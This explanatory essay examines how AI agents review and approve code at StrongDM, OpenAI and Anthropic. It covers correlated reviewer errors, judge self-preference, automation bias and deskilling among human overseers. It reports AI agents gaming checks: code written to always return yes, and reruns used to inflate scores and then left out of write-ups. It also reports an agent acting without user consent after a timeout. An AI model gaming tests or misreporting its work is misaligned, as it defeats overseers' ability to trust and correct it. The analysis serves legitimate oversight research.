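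The team puts few obstacles in the way of a merge. If a test fails intermittently, agents often run it again later. Lopopolo argues that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce so much more than people can attend to, though he says the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with less output. How easily a mistake can be corrected also depends on the product. OpenAI can fix a broken button in an internal tool within the hour, but nobody can undo a leak of a customer's medical records.

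Agents also copy whatever patterns they find, including bad ones. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They couldn't keep up, so they wrote a set of "golden principles" and had agents look for violations in the background. The agents propose small fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the architecture of a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years, or where human judgement adds the most. He also warns against assuming that the results will carry over to other projects without a similar investment. Five months is too short to show whether the architecture will stay coherent, because the original engineers are still around and remember why they set things up as they did.

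### How Claude Code approves a change

Claude Code has many more users than either of those products, and its team describes the most elaborate checks. About 90% of its code comes from Claude. A typical change goes through these steps:

1. Before the pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's reasoning, reads the change.
2. Automatic tests run on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge.
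3. A group of Claude agents looks for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and those that survive appear in order of severity.
4. A separate security review takes place. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier, a program that sorts changes by risk, decides whether nobody, one person or two people must approve.
6. The tests run again with the change added to the newest version of everything else.
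7. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, usually behind a switch that can turn the feature off. Users who have chosen the earliest releases get it next, and everyone else later.
8. The author and the engineer on call watch for trouble, and repair the change or withdraw it.

Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds of test for agents' work. An end-to-end test uses the program as a customer would. A property test tries many inputs and checks that a rule holds for all of them, such as that the tax on an order never exceeds the legal rate. A differential test runs two versions on the same inputs and compares the answers. For the gift-card repair, the old and new versions should agree on every order that doesn't include a gift card, and any disagreement means the engineer or agent has broken something else. A person can look at the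 evidence from all three tests without reading the code, although somebody still has to choose the right rule.

The team wants most pull requests to involve no more than one person, who can be the author, without any increase in faults. Google, by contrast, normally requires at least one colleague besides the author to be involved. When Anthropic announced its AI reviewer in March 2026, it said approval was "still a human call". By October, the classifier could let a change through with no human approval.

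A person must always approve changes to some parts of the code, and an agent's approval doesn't count as a person's. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's commentary on the process, lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests. The last two are sensible choices because a fault in the updater could stop Anthropic from sending out the repair, and a change to the test files could switch off the checks on everything else.

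For everything else, much depends on the classifier, because a risky change that it marks as safe may reach users without anyone looking at it. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) describes a comparable system, in which a model estimates how likely each change to Meta's code is to cause an incident and ranks it against other changes. Meta first let the system handle only changes below the 25th percentile of risk, then raised the limit to the 50th, and the share it automated rose to about 60%. The ranking is useful for deciding where to focus attention, but it is relative, so a change can be less risky than most and still be too risky to release unread.

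The AI review has also gone wrong in a way that human review rarely does. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A human reviewer would have got bored or annoyed by the fifth round and gone to talk to the author, but agents keep going unless someone sets a limit. paddo reports that the team's reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. He saw something similar in a project of his own, where every round found more bugs in refund handling, some of which may have come from the previous round's fixes.

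A long exchange between agents can therefore mean that the code is improving, or only that the reviewer keeps finding things to comment on. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions another case, in which a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code rather than the change. Anthropic's engineers describe a related problem from building their new source-control system. In a passage Willison quotes, they call AI review "incredibly effective" but sometimes "myopic", and say people had to stop Claude from over-engineering the system to meet hypothetical concerns. OpenAI's rule of continuing until every agent reviewer is satisfied seems vulnerable to the same problem.

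### What a revert rate measures

The best evidence that the Claude Code process works is that between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. This is evidence against the expectation that less human reading would quickly fill the product with broken changes. The team also tracks incidents, so that hours saved on reading don't count as a gain if people then spend them on repairs.

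The total number of reverts may still have gone up. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, reverts rose by 20%, since 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Users care about the total because they notice how many faults they run into each week, however many pull requests were merged.

It also matters what a revert is. Somebody must notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it in some other way. Roughly, then:

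reverted share = share of changes with a fault × chance that someone notices and traces it × chance that the team reverts it

A fall in the reverted share could come from any of the three terms. Better code would lower the first. But the second would fall if people who no longer read the code became slower to spot its faults, and the third would fall if the team routinely wrote a quick repair or switched the feature off instead of reverting the change. There has also been less time to find faults in a change merged in late September than in one merged in June.

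Counting changes can also mislead. If an agent splits each large change into two small ones, a team that used to merge 100 changes and revert five will merge 200 and still revert five. Merges have doubled and the reverted share has halved, but nothing has improved. This could explain part of Anthropic's result, though probably not all of it. Better models could explain another part, because Anthropic released Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 between the end of June and the start of September. The figures cover one team before and after the switch, with no similar team that kept its human reviewers for comparison.

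A revert rate is best at catching faults that break something obvious. Customers will complain within a day if the shop's software charges tax twice, but if it rounds the tax down by a penny on some orders, the error may go unnoticed until an audit two years later, by which time other changes will have been built on top of it. Duplicated code and gradual slowdowns may never lead to a revert. The Claude Code team scores the reviewer against past incidents before accepting any change to the reviewer. This method has the same limit, because only faults that somebody noticed can become test cases.

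A change to software can work as intended and still be unwanted. According to Alders (2026) in *Claude Code*, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code on 1 July 2026 that gave users about 60 seconds to answer a question from the agent before it carried on without them. Alders considers this a "misfeature". The change moved users from the first degree of delegation to the second, where silence counts as consent, and the documentation was updated only afterwards. A test of whether the timer worked would presumably have passed, but the objection was to having a timer. Regardless of whether a person or an agent approved the change, someone needed to ask if users would want it.

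Auditing a sample of approvals avoids some of these problems. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes how another software company introduced automatic approvals. At first, the team that owned the approval policy reviewed every pull request itself and compared its decisions with the system's, paying most attention to changes the system had wrongly approved. The team found its policy much too strict and loosened it. Audits were daily after the wider launch and became less frequent later.

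An audit can find faults before any customer does, but finding rare ones takes a lot of reading. If one approved change in 1,000 contains a serious fault, an auditor must read about 3,000 randomly chosen changes to have a 95% chance of coming across one. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours, a tenth of the time needed to read everything Anthropic merged on its busiest day. A large company can easily afford this. The auditor also has to recognise the fault, which is harder if she rarely reads the code.

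### Where people still decide

All three teams have kept human judgement, but at different points:

| | What people set in advance | What a change needs before merging | When a person looks at the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongDM | The rules of the factory and what the product is for | Good enough results in the scenarios | Never, by rule |
| OpenAI's internal product | Priorities, acceptance criteria, rules of architecture | Satisfied agent reviewers | If an engineer wants to, or an agent asks |
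| Claude Code | The risk policy and the list of protected files | Passing tests, no open findings, and up to two human approvals | Mainly when the policy calls for approval |

In StrongDM's process, the AI decides alone on every change, which is the fourth degree of delegation. OpenAI's process is usually at the fourth degree too, although an engineer can step in. Claude Code's process varies with the change, with a billing system repair at the first degree, where AI advises and a person approves, and a low-risk change possibly at the fourth.

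Claude Code's arrangement looks the most defensible of the three, because it directs human attention to where a mistake would do the most harm and can withdraw a bad release quickly. But it relies the most on somebody knowing in advance where the danger is. StrongDM's weakness is that if its scenarios leave out something important, no later step gives a person the chance to notice it in the code.

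In all three, people decide more before the code exists, by writing down what they want and what counts as good enough. This works well for requirements they can state, such as a start-up time, but less well for problems a reviewer recognises only on seeing them. OpenAI's team tries to capture these too, by turning review comments and users' bug reports into new rules, so that a person has to notice each kind of problem only once.

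Other companies can now buy much of this. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 24 November 2026) describes Claude Ship, three agents that review pull requests, deal with failed tests and comments, and handle approvals. The last two are still in beta. A team sets the conditions for merging in its repository's settings and, optionally, in a written policy. An administrator has to turn the agents on before they work on everyone's pull requests. A single developer can already use a related command that opens a pull request, reviews it, fixes the faults it classes as real and monitors the result for up to seven days. The command refuses to commit changes to the files that hold the agents' instructions and review rules. A person has to commit those by hand, which at least stops an agent from using the command to relax the standard for its own work.

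## When the AI reviewer misses what the AI author missed

At OpenAI and Anthropic, other AI agents now do much of the checking that people used to do. Suppose the agent repairing the online shop's gift-card fault assumes that tax is due when a customer buys a card, but local law taxes only the purchases later made with it. A reviewing agent that makes the same assumption will miss the error and approve the code.

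A reviewer who understood the law differently might have stopped the change. A second check therefore protects customers more when its errors differ from those of the first. When two checkers tend to fail on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and we can calculate how much protection is lost with a short formula.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose each of two checkers misses a share *p* of all faults. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one checker's miss tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always miss the same faults. Then:

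share of faults that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the share that two independent checkers would both miss. The second follows from the definition of correlation, which for two events that each have probability *p* is (share both miss − *p*²) ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)].

If each checker misses 10% of faults and their errors are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.5, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Suppose 1% of the changes on Anthropic's busiest day were faulty, or 300 changes. Independent checkers would let 3 of them through, and correlated checkers about 16. The table gives the number for other values.

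| Each reviewer misses | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of faults | 3 | 8.4 | 16.5 |
| 5% of faults | 0.75 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| 1% of faults | 0.03 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

With *r* at 0.5, the second reviewer misses 55% of the faults that the first one let through, even though it misses only 10% of faults overall. Better models also help less when errors are correlated. Cutting each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 1% reduces the share of faults both reviewers miss to a hundredth of its previous level if their errors are independent, but only to about an eleventh if *r* stays at 0.5.

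Two reviewers can have correlated errors without having anything in common. Say a fifth of all faults are hard, and each reviewer catches every easy fault but misses half of the hard ones at random. Each then misses 10% of all faults. Both miss a given hard fault a quarter of the time, so 5% of all faults get past both, which gives a correlation (*r*) of about 0.44. So hiring a reviewer or buying a model from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors.

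### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by combining programs whose errors were independent. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. If three versions each fail independently once in 1,000 runs, two of them will fail on the same run only about three times in a million.

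*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

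Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst passed 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

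About half the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. The shared faults turned up at both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, as in the example of the hard faults above.

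The experiment covered one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Some advocates of the method objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work.

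Cost was another obstacle, since each extra version cost about as much as the first. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have begun to experiment with them again. The old problem will return if the models make the same mistakes.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

AI reviewers often miss the same errors as AI authors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from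 the same company made more similar mistakes, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

Shared mistakes distort the results when one model grades another, because the judge marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. The judges also underrated more accurate models, since a judge that gets a question wrong can mark the right answer as wrong. An AI reviewer weaker than the AI author might therefore block good changes as well as pass bad ones.

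Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Nine models acting as judges then marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored only 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy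 rose.

Those are exam questions, and most of the models are now old. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For a panel of *n* judges, a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

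independent votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Nine judges with an *r* of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. But "wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of the 51 items may have no clear answer.

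The most recent figures come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. The three models were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The joint-miss formula gives nearly the same result. With an 8% error rate, both judges in a pair are wrong on 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if they were independent. By the formula for panels, the three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

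Ten judges based on smaller open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.21, and Hossain and colleagues found that frontier and open-weight models shared few errors with each other. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. Even so, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the weaker judges made many more errors.

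Changing the kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a separate class of judging model and found that their errors were also correlated. A company can't always detect a shared error by comparing answers, because if the error is internally consistent, there is no contradiction to find (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

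None of these tasks is code review. Judging which of two answers people prefer is partly a matter of taste, while the tax a shop charges is either right or wrong. The correlations for code could be higher or lower, so the 0.5 in the example is plausible but has not been measured.

### Whether AI judges favour their own work

Besides sharing the AI author's mistakes, an AI judge could be biased towards its own output. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges scored models from their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

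Some of this apparent favouritism probably arises because a model that can't solve a problem is also poor at judging answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer more or less at random. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by comparing how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's equally wrong answer. Only about half of the earlier findings then remained statistically significant.

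*Style, Not Self* (2026) removed the authors' names from code and found one clear case of a model favoring its own work. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other judges chose Haiku's 63% and 64% of the time. The study attributes the difference to surface style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a judge's own model, only a general preference for model-written text. If that also holds for code review, replacing a Claude reviewer with a Gemini one would remove less bias than the term "self-preference" suggests.

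The bias is easier to see when a model recognizes the work as its own or is told that it is. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), ten models rated code changes as more correct, and approved insecure ones more often, when the researchers presented the changes as the models' own. The effect was strongest when the change appeared in the model's previous turn of the conversation. This is a good reason not to let an agent write and approve work in the same session.

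### What AI reviewers catch

The example assumes that each reviewer misses 10% of faults, but real reviewers may miss more. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Single reviews by various models found between 20% and 40% of the 150 errors on average, and between 21% and 35% of the problems they reported matched a planted error. On code alone, Claude in a fresh session found 37% of the planted errors, and 47% of the problems it reported matched one.

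The reports that didn't match weren't all false alarms, because a real fault that nobody had planted also counted against the reviewer. Four of the reviewers found 35% to 58% of the factual errors but only 14% to 21% of the missing functions. A reviewer can see a wrong tax rate in the code, but no line of code shows that the agent forgot to handle gift card refunds.

This is weak evidence about current tools. The work was in Korean, the models are from early 2026 or before, and a program matched reports to errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Song also excluded one set of reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had recorded them, which raised doubts that a model had produced them.

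Figures from everyday use leave out faults that nobody noticed. This is true of Anthropic's figures on review comments and reverts, which are also vendor data. Assembled's audit came closer to comparing the AI with human reviewers and exposed many false alarms, but it would not have revealed a fault that the engineers also missed.

A company can't simply count the faults that nobody has found. Ecologists face the same difficulty with fish in a lake, and estimate the total from two catches:

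estimated total = first catch × second catch ÷ number in both

In one comparison by Song, a Claude review found 56 planted errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 found by both. Together they found 85 different errors. The formula estimates about 102 in all, so a company relying on it would think about 17 remained, when there were actually 65. The method assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently, so when they miss the same ones, it underestimates how many remain.

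### When a score becomes the goal

Tests and scores check a program without relying on anyone's opinion, but they work less well once an agent is trying to raise them. A high score normally indicates quality because good work tends to score well. If an agent can raise the score some other way, as StrongDM's agents did by writing code that always returned yes, the score no longer indicates quality. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

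A new training method that makes no difference can look like an improvement if someone reports only its best run. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average.

Something close to this happened in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an October study by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

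Both agents nevertheless reported better results. They had rerun nearly identical experiments, which made a high score by chance more likely, and their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

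Owen and Bye add that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a reviewer, AI or human, who reads only the summary may find no false sentence to object to. The evidence was in the transcripts and the list of runs. A reviewer of the gift-card repair would likewise need to see every test run, including repeats, and not just the agent's statement that the tests passed. The study covered one research task, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport routine coding.

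Approval can also become a target. OpenAI's agents revise a change until every reviewing agent is satisfied, so nearly every change they merge has full approval. That approval means the reviewers had no objections left, but a change with faults that no reviewer can see gets the same approval as a good one.

### Making the second check different

Defenders of AI review have several replies, the simplest of which is to have the reviewer start fresh, without the conversation in which the author wrote the code, as Claude Code's process does. This avoids a model's bias towards its own previous turn. But in the experiment with planted errors, a fresh session did not do significantly better than the original one, and the two found largely the same errors. The reviewer in a fresh session doesn't see the author's reasoning, but it still has the same training.

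Using a different model helps more, at least with the planted errors. Song found that one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7% of them, while two Claude reviews caught 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews caught nearly as many as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Hossain and colleagues also found that frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as Gemini models did with each other. A company that switches suppliers should therefore measure the overlap on its own past faults before relying on the switch.

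A third reply is to keep some tests hidden from the author, as StrongDM does with its scenarios. But if the agent receives the results after every attempt, it gradually learns what passes, so the team has to keep writing new tests. And if the same model writes both the code and the hidden tests from the same specification, both may contain the mistaken assumption about when gift-card tax is due.

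The strongest response is to use tools that don't depend on a model's judgement. A compiler rejects some kinds of faulty code every time, however convincing the author's explanation. A differential test of the shop's old and new versions shows which totals have changed. Machine-checked proofs give stronger assurance about properties that someone can state precisely. These tools also miss errors, but there is little reason to expect them to miss the same ones as a language model.

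*Pramana* (2026) identifies a limit to this, which is that measuring an AI judge's accuracy requires known correct answers. If another AI judge supplies them, its accuracy is also in question. Tests can supply only some of them because tests miss bugs. Somebody has to decide what the right tax is before any tool can check that the shop charges it.

People are an obvious source of different errors, though they also share blind spots, as the 27 programs showed. On the three datasets Kohli used, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, compared with a reported 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators. This suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' do, at least in judging sentences.

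A human reviewer may therefore be worth having even if she is less accurate than the AI. Suppose the first AI reviewer misses 10% of faults, and a person who misses 40% looks at the same changes. If her errors are independent of the AI's, 4% of faults get past both, compared with 5.5% for two such AI reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. She would be a better second reviewer than another AI as long as she missed fewer than 55% of faults. Her errors won't be fully independent, since some faults are hard for everyone, and the calculation assumes that she examines the change herself instead of accepting the AI's verdict.

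## Whether people can supervise work they no longer do

Many companies and several laws depend on a person to check an AI system's work independently. Suppose the online shop keeps one engineer to oversee the agents that now maintain its tax software. She wrote much of the original code, but for the past year she has approved the agents' changes and written almost no code herself. One night the shop starts charging the wrong tax in three countries, and she has to take over.

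In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, analysed much the same job in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She noticed that designers often automate a process because they consider its human operator unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be hard, and nobody has planned them as a job that a person could do well.

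### Taking over and keeping watch

One task left to human operators is taking over when the machine fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. But these skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. She may not be able to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or she misjudged her last action. She also usually has to step in after something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

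The shop's engineer also needs to know what state the process is in. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The engineer has to work this out from code she has never read, while customers are paying the wrong tax.

The other task is to watch for failures. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect failures instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

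Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the human supervisor has been given "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the person can't check each decision as the computer makes it. They can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, and it is unclear why anyone should prefer their judgement over the computer's when they disagree.

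Code review is in some ways easier than watching a reactor. The code doesn't change while the engineer reads it. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and the rough software equivalent is restoring yesterday's version of the shop, although that won't correct invoices the shop has already sent. The engineer can also check some results without being as good a programmer as the agent. For example, she can work out the correct tax on an order by hand.

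Bainbridge also worried that automated plants still depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. The shop's engineer remembers how the tax tables work, but her successor may only ever have approved changes. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process themselves for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. By her reasoning, the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. A company that bought agents to save engineers' time may be reluctant to pay for that training.

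### Automation bias and complacency

An engineer who still has the skills to check a machine's work may not use them. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments on two related problems. Complacency means checking a machine too little, typically because other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias means that people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information themselves. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow its incorrect instructions.

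Parasuraman and Manzey traced complacency and automation bias largely to how people divide their attention. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Telling a busy reviewer to concentrate is therefore unlikely to help much.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions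 for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the twelve events where it failed. But if a mistake on one of those twelve had mattered twice as much as a mistake on an ordinary event, the students would have done better without the aid.

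Distrusting the aid didn't protect the students either. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Nearly a quarter of them still followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

The same behaviour could undo much of the benefit of adding a person to an AI reviewer. Suppose the shop's engineer would miss 5% of faults working alone. The AI reviewer misses 10%, and she acts on everything it reports. If she reads the rest as carefully as she would alone, and her errors are independent of the AI's, only 0.5% of faults get past both. If she skims because the AI found nothing, and so misses 40% of the faults it overlooked, 4% get past both, which is close to the 5% she would miss alone.

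Those percentages are invented. Students working for course credit also have less at stake than an engineer whose employer could lose customers. But the students could find the right answer by glancing at a gauge, while an engineer has to read and understand the code, which gives her more reason to trust the AI's report.

### Whether accountability makes people check

An employer might try to solve this by making the overseer answer for the outcome. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the idea in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with students, a simulated flight and an imperfect aid. They told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance afterwards. Others had to justify the accuracy of their decisions, or something narrower, such as how quickly they responded. A comparison group didn't have to justify anything.

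Students who were held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds. The experiment supports the view that people take more care when they expect to be questioned, and it suggests that what they are questioned about also matters. If a company judges its reviewers by how fast they clear the queue, it makes them accountable for speed, and the experiment gives no reason to expect them to catch more of the AI's mistakes.

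Results with professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability on them did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That may mean a sense of responsibility makes pilots careful, or that careful pilots tend to feel responsible. Airline pilots answer to regulators, employers and passengers daily, so the study's extra interview may have added little.

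In another laboratory study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with help from an automated decision aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

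Holding people accountable therefore seems able to make them check more carefully, at least during an experiment. It can't give the shop's engineer enough time to read every change, or knowledge of the tax code that she has lost or never had. If she lacks that time or knowledge, making her accountable may only determine in advance who will be blamed.

### Whether skills fade

Bainbridge's claim about lost skill was recently tested in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived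 with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. Doctors found more with the system than without it, but no more than they had found unaided a few months earlier. A hospital that compared only its AI days with its other days would see a benefit, and could miss that doctors' unaided detection rate had fallen.

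The before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. This could have changed which patients the doctors saw or how fast they worked. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Three months also seems a short time for doctors averaging nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off, which would be closer to complacency than to forgetting.

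A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
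| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first after adjustment for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but apparently didn't learn to find more without it. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

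Pedersen and colleagues suggest a reason for the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a decline might disappear once the AI is gone. This would be reassuring for a hospital whose AI system breaks down for a month, but less so for the shop's engineer. Like the Polish doctors, she still uses AI, and has to judge some changes herself while agents do most of the work. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and calls that evidence an early signal.

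In both studies the doctors still handled the instrument and looked at the bowel themselves. An engineer who approves changes without reading them gets much less practice, so her skills could fade more. The closest evidence from programming is about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things generally did better than those who had it write the code.

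That result supports Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of overseers, who may need to find faults in AI-written code without having learned how. But it comes from a single short task and doesn't show whether experts forget what they know.

### What European law requires

European lawmakers have nevertheless written human oversight into several laws. The oldest of the current rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must still let that person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

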